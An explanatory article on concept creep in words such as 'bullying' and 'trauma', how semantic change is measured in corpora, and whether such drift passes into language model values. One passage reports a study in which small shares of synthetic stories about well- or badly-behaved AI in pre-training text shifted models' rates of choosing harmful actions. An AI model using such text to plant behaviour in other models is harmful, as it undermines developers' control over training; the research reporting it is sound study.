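# How Changes in Moral Vocabulary Pass from Training Text into Language Model Values

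## What does it mean for a model to inherit a change in moral vocabulary?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote at different times. Some moral words in that text have changed in meaning over recent decades. One such change is concept creep, the gradual widening of concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma. These concepts come to cover new kinds of cases (horizontal creep) and milder ones (vertical creep). The psychologist Nick Haslam described concept creep in 2016. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports that searches of historical text have since found it for some words, with mixed results for others.

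A model trained on text whose moral vocabulary has changed may learn only the new usage, or it may also come to approve, condemn and advise differently. A value disposition is a model's stable tendency to judge, advise or act the same way across differently worded prompts. Inherited normative drift is a difference in these dispositions caused by change over time in the moral language of the training text.

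### One act, two models

In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) wrote 66 short scenes to measure how widely people apply words for harm. They asked readers whether each scene was an example of bullying, prejudice, trauma or mental disorder. In one scene, Arlene works in sales at a large company where colleagues play practical jokes on one another. The jokes embarrass her and she has asked for them to stop, but someone still occasionally plays one on her.

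Suppose a user gives this scene to two models, one trained only on text up to 1975 and the other on text up to 2025, and asks each whether it is bullying. The older model answers no and the newer one yes, which would fit the history of the word. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) recounts that in the 1970s "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Later usage also covered workplaces, shunning and online abuse, and no longer required intent, repetition or superior power. The scene falls outside the older meaning because Arlene is an adult among equals, and it leaves open whether anyone means to hurt her.

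The answers alone don't show whether the two models differ in judgement or only in the word they use. Both models might describe the pranks as bad behaviour that should stop, and differ only in the label they give it. Or the older model might treat the pranks as ordinary office fun while the newer one advises a formal complaint. To distinguish these cases, one has to ask both models again, without using the word, whether the colleagues should stop and whether the company should discipline them. If the answers now match, only the word has changed; otherwise, the judgement has changed too.

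In people, how broadly someone defines harm is related to their moral judgements but separable from them. McGrath and Haslam define the breadth of a harm concept as a matter of word meaning, distinct from moral judgement. Among 301 American online workers, breadth correlated at 0.44 with how much weight a person gave to harm in deciding what is right, so the two are far from identical. Still, calling something "bullying" also condemns it. Haslam and colleagues cite research in which people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more inclined to think the man in a case of workplace sexism deserved punishment. Labels can also have practical effects. If a company's code forbids "bullying" and an assistant sorts the complaints, what happens to Arlene's complaint depends on how broadly the assistant applies the word, regardless of how it answers when asked whether pranks are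 wrong.

The 1975 model is imaginary. Researchers have built vintage models, which are trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, but the training text for those compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) ends in 1875, 1899, 1900, 1913 or 1930. The meaning of "bullying" began to widen only after these dates. Copyright is one reason for the early cutoffs. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) chose the end of 1930 for their model Talkie because American works published up to then are in the public domain.

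*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared two models, Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on twelve unfinished sentences that each model had to complete with a verdict and a reason. Each sentence named an act, such as spanking a child or a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household, without using a moral word. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve, so models can judge an act differently even when the prompt contains no contested label.

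It is less certain how much of that difference comes from the date of the text. The researchers deliberately chose contested topics, so ten in twelve is not an estimate for moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial completions before the researchers restricted it to two verdicts. The two models also differ in size and in how their developers trained them. Even with perfectly matched models, the difference could come from the vocabulary of the text or from the opinions in it, since both changed between 1930 and the 2020s.

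### Three changes that text can undergo

A word's salience, or how often it occurs relative to all words in a collection, can rise without any change in its meaning. If schools start a campaign against playground fights, newspapers will use "bullying" more often, but still in its 1970s sense.

A moral word's meaning may widen. Researchers estimate this through the word's semantic breadth, the variety of contexts in which it is used. A word can widen without anyone thinking worse of the acts it newly covers. A writer who always found Arlene's colleagues unkind may simply start to call them bullies. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, describes the phenomenon without appealing to meaning, as people becoming inclined to use a term for a problem in a wider variety of cases and to accept it when others do. People could complain of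 unwanted, disrespectful advances in the street before they could call them sexual harassment, and Kitsik argues that the broader label does little to help or hinder what they can communicate. It may, however, change how much collective attention, money and time the problem receives.

Finally, attitudes to an act may change while the words keep their meanings. In 1936 the Gallup poll asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Opinion has changed a great deal since then, without any word for harm needing to take on a broader meaning.

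The three changes often happen together, so a count of words is weak evidence about attitudes. The distinction matters as much for models, because each change gives a model something different to learn from in training.

### How a model learns from text

A training corpus is the text from which developers train a model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the writer used more probable. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the model that pre-training alone produces a base model. It can continue documents in the manner of many different writers.

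A model is given a document that describes Arlene's pranks and then begins a sentence of comment. If "bullying" has become more frequent in the corpus, the model is somewhat more likely to predict the word almost anywhere. If writers now apply it to a wider range of acts, the model is more likely to predict it after a scene as mild as this one. If attitudes toward such acts have hardened, the model is more likely to predict disapproval, whether or not the word appears. These changes follow from the training objective. The objective does not test whether the writers applied the word correctly, and it does not by itself determine whether the model will judge a new act as they would.

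Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, preferences between answers or written principles to make its replies helpful and acceptable. Marks and colleagues think of this as refining one character, the Assistant, from among the many the model learned to imitate in pre-training.

The training phases differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained first on about 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, then on some 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in post-training, less than one per cent of the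 first stage. But token counts are a poor guide to influence, because post-training acts directly on the replies that users see.

### Three things called a model's values

When people talk about a model's values, they may mean its knowledge of what some group believes. For example, a model trained on text up to 2025 could correctly report that psychologists in 1975 would not have called Arlene's case bullying. They may instead mean its default judgement when nobody has told it whose view to take. Or they may mean how it acts during a task, such as whether it passes Arlene's complaint to a manager and how it words its reply to her.

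A model can understand a value and still show little of it in its choices. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of ten basic human values, such as security or benevolence. When told to pick the action that matched a named value, four leading models did so 88.7% of the time on average. But when ten models could choose freely, their actions correlated at only 0.32 with their answers to a standard 40-item values questionnaire. Human participants showed a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.41.

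A survey item consists of a question and a scale, and nothing further depends on the answer, so it measures a model's default judgement but not its conduct. If the researcher adds a description of a person whose answer the model should give, the same item instead measures the model's knowledge of a group. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values in Large Language Models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found this method in wide use. Huang and colleagues' scenarios come closer to testing conduct, but choosing one of four written options still differs from handling a real complaint. The gap between abstract and contextual answers also depends on the format. In the experiments of *Mind the Gap* (2026), agreement between them rose when models could stay neutral on the abstract questions. It fell to about zero or below when they could stay neutral in the scenarios,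 because many then chose "depends" or declared the options equal.

Even a model's default judgement varies with the writing task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices within different writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the answers far more than rewording the prompt did. Rates of exchange between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47, though broad rankings across categories remained stable. A survey in one setting could therefore show a difference between models from different periods that disappears in another setting, and such a difference would not count as a value disposition.

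### The path in five links

To reach a model's values and affect people, a change in moral vocabulary has to pass from society to text, then to a training corpus, a base model, an assistant, and finally back to society. No published study follows one dated change in a moral word through all five steps. The evidence covers individual steps and comes from different models and often different subjects, so any statement that connects two steps is an inference.

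A change in moral vocabulary passes from society into text only if it appears in what people write and in what survives. Most people need not have made the change. Yakura and colleagues point out that historical collections over-represent literate and well-connected groups and hold less evidence of everyday speech. If academics and journalists broaden a word's meaning and few others follow, the written record will overstate the shift, while a change confined to conversation will hardly appear in it.

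Developers decide what goes into the training corpus by selecting and filtering text, removing duplicates, and repeating what they consider good. For a model to inherit a change in moral vocabulary, the corpus must include enough text written after the change, and older text must not outweigh it. Ettinger and colleagues left out a large part of their cleaned pool and repeated higher-quality documents to improve the model's abilities, but these choices may also have affected which period's usage prevails. Documents can also be misdated. Some information about the Second World War and the United Nations reached Talkie despite a filter for anachronisms.

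For a base model to inherit a change in moral vocabulary from its corpus, training must produce a tendency that carries over to acts the corpus never labelled, not just knowledge that people now call certain acts bullying. The best evidence that text can do this comes from a study of how models learn from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, varying only the material about AI systems in the training text. When synthetic stories of well-behaved AI made up about 1% of that text, the models' choice of harmful actions fell from 45% to 9% on test questions matched to the stories, and from 40% to 6% on questions without matching stories. Stories of badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. A small share of text can thus change a model's choices substantially, but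 the study used thousands of purpose-written documents per question, so it is an extrapolation to expect the same effect from a word whose meaning widened slowly across ordinary prose.

When developers post-train the base model into an assistant, the tendency must survive or grow stronger. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, much of the difference survived. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour, the model pre-trained on good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. But the model pre-trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so an effect can change direction at this stage. Post-training can also introduce moral language from its own period, and the resulting drift would not come from the pre-training corpus. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade Talkie's replies,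 and they concede that this inevitably shaped Talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways.

For drift to pass back to society, people who use the assistant must adopt its words or judgements and keep them. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral verdicts. Those who talked with Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The experiment measured beliefs about the past, not the participants' own standards, and did so minutes after the conversation. Passing drift on would require a more lasting effect on many more people, who would then write in the assistant's terms or publish its text. That usage could then enter the next training corpus, which might begin value lock-in, the entrenchment of one period's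 values through repetition by AI systems.

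## How is change in a moral word measured?

A researcher has to show that a moral word changed in the text, and by how much, before asking whether a model inherited the change. Researchers usually compare the language of different periods using a diachronic corpus, which is a collection of dated documents. A count can show that writers use "trauma" more often, and other methods can show that they use it in more varied settings or beside milder words. None of these methods shows directly that writers now think worse of the same events.

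### Counting words

Researchers measure a word's salience by dividing the number of times it occurs in texts from a period by the total number of words in those texts. Suppose "bullying" occurs 50 times in 10 million words from 1980 and 400 times in 20 million words from 2015. The raw count has risen eightfold, but the frequency has risen only fourfold, from 5 to 20 per million. Anyone can check this figure, and calculating it requires no theory of meaning. However, every occurrence counts the same, whether the writer condemns bullying, denies that it happened or cites the title of a school policy.

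Researchers use word lists to measure a theme rather than a single word. The best known for moral language is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, in which psychologists sorted a few hundred words and word stems under headings such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Software counts the matches in a text, and researchers treat the share of words under a heading as a sign of how much the text deals with that concern. The matching doesn't account for context, so "safe" counts under care even in a sentence about a bank's safe, and "abuse" counts under harm even when the subject is abuse of a tax rule. A rise under one heading can also come from a single fashionable word, so researchers should check which words produced it.

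### One vector for each period

The words that occur near a word give some evidence of its meaning. A word embedding turns this evidence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this cosine.

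Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained separate vectors for every decade of several large collections, including Google Books. The vectors of two decades are not comparable at first. Some of the training is random, so one decade's whole set may come out rotated relative to the next even if no word has changed. They therefore looked for the rotation that brings the two sets as close together as possible:

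R = the Q that minimises ‖Q·W(t) − W(t+1)‖, with QᵀQ = I

Here W(t) holds the vectors of all words in decade t, and the condition on Q preserves the angles between words within a decade. After this step, known as orthogonal Procrustes alignment, a word's change is the cosine distance between its old and new vectors. The method works as long as most of the vocabulary has stayed fairly stable, because the stable words determine the rotation.

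They tested it on 28 shifts that historians of English had already documented. "Gay", for instance, moved from "cheerful" towards "homosexual", and "broadcast" from scattering seed to transmitting signals. On the full English part of Google Books, the best of three ways of making vectors got the direction of every shift right, and 89% of the trends were statistically significant. Finding unknown changes proved harder. For each method, they listed the ten words that had moved most in fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the changes genuine for the best method, four for another and one for the last. "Male" appeared on one list because books had begun to discuss gender equality, although the word's meaning had not changed.

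The larger difficulty for concept creep is that one vector per decade blends all uses of a word. If the vector for "trauma" moves away from "fracture" and towards "childhood", the word's meaning may have widened as new uses joined the old ones, or the new uses may have replaced the old. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to know how spread out the uses are.

### One vector for each use

Newer methods give every occurrence of a word its own vector. The vector is a list of numbers that a language model computes for the word when it processes the whole sentence, so "trauma" in a surgeon's note and "trauma" in a memoir get different vectors. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes two ways to use these vectors to measure change. Researchers can pool all the uses from a period, or they can first sort the uses into clusters that represent senses and track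 the size of each cluster.

Semantic breadth belongs to the pooled kind. Baes and Haslam (2026), in *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, define it as the average cosine distance between all distinct pairs of uses within a year. For n uses:

Breadth = (sum of the distances of all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Take an invented example with three uses of "trauma" in 1980 and three in 2015. Three uses make three pairs.

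| Invented data | Pairwise similarities | Pairwise distances | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2015 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.40 |

Breadth has doubled, as one would expect if writers had extended "trauma" from injuries to bereavement and humiliation. A change in the kinds of text collected could also produce this result. Suppose the 1980 sentences all come from surgical reports, while the 2015 sentences come from a surgical report, a memoir and a sports column. If memoirists and sports columnists already used the word in 1980 as they did in 2015, the figures would be the same even though no group of writers had changed its usage.

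The same thing can happen with millions of words. If two uses from the same genre are 0.20 apart on average and two from different genres are 0.60 apart, a collection of only surgical reports has a breadth of 0.20. If the collection later becomes half reports and half memoirs, half of all pairs mix genres, and breadth rises to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing breadth separately within each genre, or by drawing the same share of sentences from each genre in every period. If breadth rises among the reports alone and among the memoirs alone, a shift in the balance between them can't be the cause.

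A rise in breadth does not prove a new sense either, as Baes and Haslam found with 109,940 sentences containing "schizophrenia" in American news from 1985 to 2025. Breadth rose steadily, by about 0.015 over the forty years. To test whether new senses were responsible, they took three senses from the Oxford English Dictionary: the psychiatric condition, a "split personality", and a metaphor for contradictory attitudes. A language model trained on dated dictionary quotations generated example sentences for each sense in each five-year period. The researchers then measured how close each news sentence was to these examples and used human labels to set the cutoff for a match.

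The psychiatric sense made up 92% to 96% of the classified uses in every period. Baes and Haslam attribute the rise in breadth mainly to reporters mentioning the illness in more settings, such as treatment, law and policy, though they note that changes in genre can also raise the score. Their strict thresholds left about 16% of sentences unclassified, so they may have undercounted the rarer senses.

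Concept creep can occur even when a word's senses stay stable. Someone who calls a bombing a trauma and someone who calls a harsh email a trauma may both be using the psychological sense in the dictionary. Counting senses would not show how much the concept had widened between the two uses.

### Sentiment, intensity and breadth

Breadth doesn't measure whether a word has become harsher or milder. Naomi Baes, Nick Haslam and Ekaterina Vylomova brought these questions together in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, whose SIBling framework is named for sentiment, intensity and breadth. They also recommend tracking salience and the themes of neighbouring words. One of their tools for tracking themes is a list of 17 words related to pathology.

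Sentiment is how positive or negative a word's associations are. The researcher collects the words that occur within five places of the target word, on either side. Each is looked up in a set of ratings published in 2013, in which people scored nearly 14,000 English words from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). The sentiment score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how often each neighbour occurs and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

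Intensity is how emotionally charged the associations are. The calculation is the same except that the ratings run from "extremely calm" to "extremely agitated". Researchers can also count intensifying words near the target. They measure breadth with the pairwise distances described above, but between vectors for whole sentences.

The dimensions fit the two directions of concept creep fairly well. Horizontal creep should raise breadth, because the word is used in new kinds of situation. Vertical creep should lower intensity, because the words around it become less intense, as when "trauma" appears less often near "massacre" and more often near "deadline". But nearby words are only indirect evidence of a change in meaning. If academic prose as a whole became drier, the intensity of nearly every word in it would fall, including words whose meaning had not changed. Researchers therefore need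 to compare the word with one they have no reason to expect to creep. In the study that introduced SIBling, the neutral word "perception" also became broader, so some of the broadening of a harm word may come from changes in the collection of texts rather than in the word's meaning.

### Testing the methods on planted changes

Testing whether such scores work requires words whose history is known. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) explains how researchers usually build a test set. People read pairs of sentences from two periods and judge how close the word's meaning is in each pair. Software uses these judgments to group similar uses of the word. The more the groups' shares differ between the two periods, the more the word is counted as having changed. Researchers then compare how well different methods rank the words by degree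 of change. The best-known test of this kind is SemEval-2020 Task 1, which covers English, German, Swedish and Latin.

This test defines change as a change in a word's list of senses, an approach that *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) criticises. As a result, the test may miss a change in a moral word that keeps its senses but becomes gentler or spreads to milder cases of the same thing.

In *LSC-Eval*, Baes, Merx and colleagues (2025) introduced changes of a known kind and size into text. They used 871,337 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2019 and studied six terms: abuse, anxiety, depression, mental health, mental illness and trauma. For sentiment and intensity, they chose emotionally neutral sentences and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each one in both directions. For example, "Childhood trauma is a key risk factor for psychopathology" became a sentence about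 a "critical and devastating" risk factor in the high-intensity version and a "notable but moderate" one in the low-intensity version. GPT-4o followed examples written by a psychologist.

They simulated greater breadth differently, by replacing a related word with the target word in existing sentences. For example, they changed "anxiety" to "depression" in a sentence reporting that Iranian students showed more anxiety than British ones. Choosing related words makes the test harder and more realistic. Earlier experiments had mostly merged the uses of unrelated words. *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data* (2020) points out that computers detect such artificial changes more easily than real ones, because a word's new sense usually develops from an old one.

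The researchers then built samples of up to 50 sentences, of which 20% to 100% were altered. All three SIBling scores moved in the intended direction. When the share of altered sentences increased by one standard deviation, intensity rose or fell by 0.64 standard deviations, depending on whether the sentences had been made more or less intense. Breadth rose by 0.43. Sentiment changed more with positive rewriting (0.61) than with negative rewriting (0.31).

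XL-LEXEME, a leading method, did much worse. It is a language model trained to recognise whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and researchers commonly use it to give each word an overall change score. Even with every sentence replaced, that score failed to detect the planted changes in sentiment and intensity. It detected the change in breadth for only two of the six terms.

XL-LEXEME's training probably explains part of the failure. A cheerful and a gloomy sentence about depression use the word in the same sense, so a model trained to match senses is unlikely to place them far apart. The formula also contributes, because it compares the distance between two groups of uses with the larger of the distances within them. Suppose a word's uses spread out around an unchanged centre and breadth rises from 0.20 to 0.40, as in the invented example. In large samples, the average distance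 between an early and a late use is then about 0.31, which is less than the 0.40 within the late group, so the score shows no change. Baes and colleagues got a stronger response to planted broadening when they put the same XL-LEXEME vectors into the breadth formula. With that formula, XL-LEXEME also beat the simpler sentence model on four of the six terms.

The success of the sentiment and intensity scores is unsurprising, because they are averages over emotional words, and GPT-4o, when told to make sentences more emotional, did so largely by adding such words. The experiment shows that the scores respond when the language around a word changes, but it can't show that people came to understand "trauma" differently, because nobody's understanding changed. The planted broadening is also flawed because, as Baes and colleagues acknowledge, some borrowed sentences may make little sense with the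 new word in them.

### Faults in the evidence and their remedies

Harm words tend to become common in the same decades that their meanings widen, and frequency affects the measurements. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so it varies between samples even if the word's meaning stays the same. Hamilton and colleagues proposed a law that frequent words change meaning more slowly. According to the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), later work questioned whether some of the proposed laws of meaning change were real, and the matter remained open.

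One remedy is to use the same number of sentences from every period. When Baes and Haslam capped their sample at 500 sentences a year, the rise in the breadth of "schizophrenia" hardly shrank. Adding frequency to their statistical model cut the yearly rise by almost half, though the trend remained significant. It also eliminated the trend in another of their measures, the movement of a word's average vector. But if writers use a word more often because it now covers more cases, removing the effect of frequency also removes some of the creep.

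Shuffling is a more direct check. The researcher assigns the sentences to periods at random, so that every period contains the same mixture, and repeats the calculation. Any trend that remains must come from the method. When Baes and colleagues shuffled natural and altered sentences in this way, the trends flattened.

Google Books contains roughly 6% of all books ever published, by Hamilton and colleagues' estimate, but the kinds of books in it change over time, and no formula removes that problem. When they searched the full English collection for the words that had changed most, scientific terms dominated the list because the sample had come to include more science. They switched to fiction for that search, and dropped the 2000s because Google had changed how it selected books. Even in fiction, "special" and "cover" appeared among the most changed words, apparently because of advertisements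 printed on book covers. They also used the Corpus of Historical American English, whose compiler balanced its genres. It contains about 410 million words, compared with 850 billion in Google's English books, so fewer of the known shifts reached statistical significance. A careful study would use both and trust a trend more if it appears in each.

The software that turns scanned books into text also makes mistakes. Before about 1800, English printers often used a long form of the letter s that looks much like an f. If software reads "abuse" as "abufe", a count of "abuse" will be too low for the eighteenth century and will seem to jump when printers dropped the letter. Researchers can search for the misread forms as well, or start after 1800. Poor scans may also distort breadth, because garbled neighbouring words probably make a word's uses look more different from one another than they are.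 This would inflate the word's breadth in older text and hide a real widening later on. Researchers can estimate how serious these errors are by checking a sample from each decade against the page images.

Word lists introduce a subtler error because people compile them at one date and apply them to text from another. Baes and colleagues cite "retarded" as an originally neutral term for intellectual disability that has become highly pejorative. If a 1970 abstract places it near "mental health", a modern rating makes the passage look hostile, though its author may have meant no hostility. Early text then scores as too negative, and a real decline in sentiment since 1970 would look smaller than it was. A list of moral words can also omit older terms. Victorian writers complained of "ill-usage" where a modern writer would say "abuse", so a list that contains only the modern word can make a change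 of vocabulary look like a growing concern with harm.

The same risk affects language models that turn sentences into vectors, since most of their training text is recent. Such a model may place an ambiguous use of "trauma" from 1970 closer to the present meaning than its author would have. Methods that work with visible evidence are easier to check. The software toolkit *SynFlow* (2026) records which words fill particular grammatical positions around a target word, such as the objects of the verb "abuse", and compares these profiles over time. Its developers report that this approach ranked above many neural systems on SemEval-2020. Researchers can then see which nouns and verbs produced a score and read them in their original sentences.

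The equivalent precaution for word lists is to build the list from text of each period, with readers judging the words in context. Where that is impractical, researchers can at least leave out words whose vectors have changed a lot and check whether the trend remains.

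## How has moral vocabulary changed in books, news and research?

Words for harm have become more common in English-language books since about 1980, and words for prejudice spread quickly through American news in the 2010s. Some harm words also took on wider meanings, more clearly in academic psychology than in general writing. Evidence is mixed on whether these words now cover milder cases.

### The six original cases

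In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) used case studies of six concepts whose definitions researchers had loosened or extended to argue that psychologists had widened many of their concepts for negative human experiences and behaviour. The table draws on summaries by Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, and by Kitsik.

| Concept | Earlier meaning in psychology | Later additions |
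|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Physical or sexual abuse of children by adults | Emotional abuse, neglect, conduct between adults |
| Addiction | Bodily dependence on a substance | Compulsive gambling or shopping |
| Bullying | Repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child | Adult workplaces, single or unintended acts, greater weight on the victim's view of events |
| Mental disorder | A smaller range of problems | More kinds of problem, with looser criteria for some conditions |
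| Prejudice | Open hostility to ethnic or racial groups | Other groups, unconscious bias, anxiety or condescension |
| Trauma | Life-threatening events outside normal experience that happen to the person | Indirect experience and more common stressful events |

Specialists agree on what a definition covers, but other writers may ignore it. Official definitions may have loosened less than critics suppose. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (Pisl, Bucur and Podina, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of successive editions of the DSM, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which found no evidence that diagnoses in general had come to cover milder cases. Some diagnoses did expand, and *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* (Xiao, Baes and colleagues, 2023) gives attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as an example.

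### How often the words occur

*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked 304 words and word stems from the Moral Foundations Dictionary through Google Books from 1900 to 2007. It expressed each term's yearly frequency as a percentage of that term's peak, then averaged the terms in each category. Common and rare words therefore counted equally, so a single fashionable word could not produce the trend.

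Harm words became slightly less frequent until about 1960, apart from short rises around the two world wars, and then rose steeply from about 1980. A straight line fitted from 1900 doesn't show this rise, because the correlation between their frequency and the year is almost zero (−0.06) over the whole period.

General moral terms such as "good", "evil" and "wrong" also rebounded sharply after 1980, as did words for purity. Both groups had declined for most of the century. Concept creep might explain the rise in harm words, but it doesn't explain the rise in purity words. Some of the rise in harm words may therefore be part of a broader return of moral language, which Wheeler and colleagues tentatively connect with conservative governments and political polarisation. Words for fairness declined on average from the late 1970s, but the trends for individual words varied so much that the average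 isn't very informative.

The growing share of science in Google Books should have made moral language less common, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise. But the researchers did not know where the books were published, and a shift from British to American books could have affected the result.

The use of some words rose far more than the average. According to the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*, a summary of work by Haslam's research group, books now mention "trauma" six times as often as half a century ago, and psychology articles 25 times as often.

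The book counts stop in 2007, just before the best-documented change in news. *Prevalence of Prejudice-Denoting Words in News Media Discourse* (2021), by David Rozado and co-authors, covers 27 million news and opinion articles published by 47 popular American outlets between 1970 and 2019. Words for prejudice about ethnicity, gender, sexuality and religion became markedly more frequent in most outlets between 2010 and 2019, and the increase appears to have sped up partway through the decade. The fact-checking site PolitiFact notes that the study found the rise in outlets of every political leaning, and that words for racism were the most frequent. It also reports that Rozado later said use of the terms in the same publications fell in 2021 and 2022, though it is unclear whether the fall continued. A training corpus that ended in 2020 would include the rise but not the later fall.

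*Mentions of Prejudice in News Media* (Rozado, 2023) describes these as terms people use to denounce prejudice. The counts can't show whether every use was a denunciation, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to PolitiFact.

The meaning of "racism" had also been changing. Kitsik cites the sociologists Miles and Brown, who write that after the Second World War the word mainly referred to the belief that some races are naturally superior. Writers later applied it to any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, whether or not anyone intends it to. The word's rise in news could therefore reflect its broader meaning as well as more reporting of the same acts.

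### Which words became broader

Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, studied how the meanings of addiction, bullying, harassment, prejudice and trauma changed in a corpus of 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals. For each decade from the 1980s to the 2010s, they estimated the breadth of each word's meaning from ten random samples of 50 uses. Since the 1990s, addiction, bullying and harassment had broadened, trauma had stayed about as broad, and prejudice had narrowed somewhat.

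Vylomova and Haslam then repeated the analysis with a different kind of word vector and added a corpus of general American English from 1970 to 2017. This corpus had about 237 million words after cleaning and included fiction, magazines, newspapers, non-fiction books and broadcast speech. They write in their abstract that "most concepts became broader and milder", but their detailed results are less uniform. Addiction, bullying and harassment again broadened after the 1990s, while trauma and prejudice changed little overall. The changes were also clearer in psychology than in the general corpus.

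In psychology abstracts of the 1980s, the words closest in meaning to "addiction" included "heroin" and "narcotic". By the 2010s they included "internet", "gaming" and "cybersex". In general text, "addiction" remained a word about drugs, and its association with "opiate" grew stronger over the last two decades. A model that learned the word from American newspapers and novels would probably be less likely to apply it to smartphones than a model that learned it from psychology journals.

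"Bullying" broadened in psychology from the 1990s to the 2000s, then narrowed in the 2010s. In general text, its breadth hardly changed. "Harassment" broadened in general text only in the 2000s. It appeared there with "complaint", "allegation" and "lawsuit", while psychologists increasingly associated it with online abuse.

A single breadth score can also miss a change that fits Haslam's account. In psychology, "prejudice" narrowed during the 2010s but also moved closer in meaning to "microinsult" and "microassault", terms for subtle slights. "Trauma" shifted from physical injury towards psychological distress without becoming much broader, as we would expect if new uses partly replaced old ones.

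Another study by the same group, described in *What is trauma?*, found that "trauma" did broaden. Between 1970 and the late 2010s, the word came to appear in a wider range of contexts in news, fiction and academic articles. The two results may be compatible, because Vylomova and Haslam's models for separate decades begin with the 1980s and would miss an earlier change. The studies also used different methods. The claim that "trauma" has broadened is therefore less secure than the claim that people use it more often.

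Most of the five words changed in meaning more between the 1980s and the 1990s than in any later decade. Sparse data may have exaggerated this early change, because "harassment" occurs rarely in the 1980s and "prejudice" occurs fewer than 100 times a year before the early 2000s. If the timing is right, though, much of the change came before the web became a mass medium and news coverage of prejudice surged.

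Haslam proposed that widened concepts spread from academic language into public use. The weaker changes in general text are consistent with this, but they would also appear if psychologists and general writers had responded to the same events, and psychologists had responded more strongly.

### Whether the words now cover milder cases

Researchers have mostly tested for vertical creep by combining the sentiment and intensity of nearby words into a single severity score. *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 825,628 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2017 and found that "trauma" had come to appear in less severe contexts, as the theory predicts.

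Xiao and colleagues expected the same of "anxiety" and "depression". They used psychology abstracts and general American text from 1970 to 2018, removed texts that mentioned the Great Depression, and scored severity on a scale from 2 to 18. Severity rose for both words in both corpora. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in psychology, where the year accounted for 73% of the variation in annual scores, and weakest for "anxiety" in general text, where it accounted for 13%.

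This is because the words used near "anxiety" changed. In psychology abstracts of the 1970s, "anxiety" most often appeared near "test", "state" and "measure". In later decades it appeared near "depression", "disorder" and "symptom", which score between 9.8 and 11.8, compared with an average of 7.9. Writers had begun to treat anxiety as a clinical matter and to mention it alongside depression.

This result doesn't rule out vertical creep. Suppose a student who is nervous before an exam starts to describe the feeling as a symptom of an anxiety disorder. The word "anxiety" now covers a milder case, but the words used near it are more severe. Xiao and colleagues accept that clinical language for everyday distress may be one way vertical creep happens. If so, the severity score can rise even as a concept spreads to milder cases, so the score alone can't show whether vertical creep has occurred.

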